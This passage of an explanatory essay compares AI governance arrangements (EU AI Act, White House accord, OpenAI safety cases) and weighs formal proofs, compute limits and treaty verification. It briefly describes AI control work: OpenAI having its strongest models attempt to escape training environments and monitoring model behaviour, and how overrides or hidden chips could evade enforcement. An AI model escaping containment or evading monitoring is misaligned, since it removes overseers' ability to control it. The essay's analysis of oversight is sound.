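| Arrangement | Force | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law (SB 315) | State law | Audits |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law | Documents, model evaluations and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |
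| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Inspection by outsiders working inside the company |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company policy | A written argument about each major training run |

None of them is known to require a formal proof. The EU law gives the European Commission the strongest powers, since it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers calculate these totals themselves, so a certificate like the one in the pact would fit existing law here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's risk assessments under both laws. These assessments cover the models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally.

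The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators may find problems that no specification covers, which a proof checker can't do. But rivals and foreign governments have to trust both the evaluators and the company that lets them in.

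OpenAI's safety cases come closest to what advocates of guaranteed safe AI want. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

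The procedure relies on people to look for weaknesses. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover how the model is trained, contained and monitored. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, but apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use.

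A safety case can include a formal proof as one piece of evidence, most naturally in the section on containment, because engineers have already proved that the seL4 kernel keeps programs isolated from each other. At present the evidence is mostly empirical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company has its strongest models try to escape from the training environment and how it monitors what models do, but a rival cannot check the results from outside.

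### The burden of proof gains support without formal proof

OpenAI's public position on who has to supply the evidence changed during 2026. In June, it proposed requiring CAISI, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI's role would only be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", according to the proposal as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September, Lehane (2026), writing on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

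At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The industry would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise them as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The proposal is close to the rule Dalrymple and colleagues recommended in 2024, but doesn't require a mathematical guarantee.

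OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model reaches a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The company's chief scientist also concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof of a score on an agreed text could let outsiders verify that score and, if all laboratories used the same method, help them compare results. It would not make perplexity a better measure of danger. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

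### Cost and competition

Safeguards slow developers down. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also reported significant delays to its research. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its pause in September as a reason for common standards.

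Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal guarantees could become cheaper than repeated testing, because developers can reuse a world model and a specification. Suppose testing costs $12 million for each new AI, while a formal guarantee costs $100 million to set up plus $2 million for each AI. The guarantee is cheaper from the eleventh AI onwards. But if the world changes so much that developers have to rebuild the model after every fifth AI, the guarantee never becomes cheaper. A fast takeoff would produce many new AI systems in a short time, and would also change the world they act in.

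Developers may lose more from reduced performance than from producing the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds, who calls tool AI unstable because a simple loop can turn it into an agent, also thinks it is uncompetitive. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved as well as an agent could. This is plausible for designing a circuit, where engineers can write down what they want, but much less plausible for running a company or comforting a patient. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

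Omohundro largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about instability. He says infrastructure needs proof-checking gatekeepers because it is easy to turn a tool into an agent. He thinks the problem would be simpler if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate, but recent small models made him suspect that AI on a phone might be powerful enough to do harm. If he is right, a pact on large clusters would miss some of the danger, and safety would depend on protecting the things an AI might attack.

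A pact can reduce the pressure to compete only if countries don't expect to benefit from cheating. Suppose a country gains 10 units of advantage if its secret training run goes undetected and loses 30 if its rival finds out. It would then expect to benefit from cheating if the chance of detection were below 25%. Signed readings make detection almost certain on declared chips, so a country that wanted to cheat would use hidden ones. Whether the pact holds therefore depends on how likely inspectors are to find hidden chips.

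### Who may set the specifications

A proof shows that a system follows a rule, but not that the rule is fair or that anybody had the right to impose it. Two countries that have already trained models with 10^26 operations might set the limit there partly to keep a third country from catching up, and certificates of compliance with that limit would be just as valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk to accept. They argue that written specifications make this easier because outsiders can read and dispute them. OpenAI also says society should decide how far AI may surpass people. Neither explains how billions of people would reach such a decision, or what happens if countries disagree.

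Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formal rules for changing the rules, which might specify a voting procedure or require every new rule to obey local law. A computer could then check that a change had the necessary votes, but people would still have to decide who gets a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that companies can gain control over the governments meant to regulate them, and they warn that technical safety work would not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence did this to its national government.

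Automatic enforcement makes these choices more serious. A judge can excuse a hospital that breaks a badly written rule in an emergency, but a chip that runs only approved code applies the rule even then. If the designers add an emergency override, whoever controls it can also use it to escape the rules.

### What rivals would have to agree in advance

At the rate in the example, the declared cluster would reach the limit of 10^26 operations in 80 days, and one ten times as large would reach it in eight. If the countries exchanged readings once a month, the larger cluster could pass the limit and finish its training more than three weeks before the rival saw the figures. The countries would need daily readings, or chips that stop unless they receive a new permit.

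Countries that had only weeks could not negotiate such a system from the beginning. They would need to have already agreed on a statement of the limit, a register of chips and a proof checker that both sides had examined. They would also need a procedure for handling bugs found in the checker, as happened with Lean in July 2026. Most of the chips would have to contain the necessary hardware by the time the takeoff began, since manufacturers usually need years to design a new chip and replace the old ones.

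Above all, the parties need to settle what happens when a certificate is missing or fails its check. If training may continue while officials discuss the failure, a developer can gain weeks by sending a faulty certificate. If training has to stop, a technical fault could halt an honest developer's work and leave its rival ahead. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that both sides pause during a short failure, though each could then halt the other by failing on purpose.

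Little of this is in place. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, which could eventually cover when a formal proof counts as such evidence. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company said these standards would not automatically require licences, pre-release reviews or approval for new models. Under such standards, a developer without a certificate could keep developing and releasing models unless a separate law stopped it.
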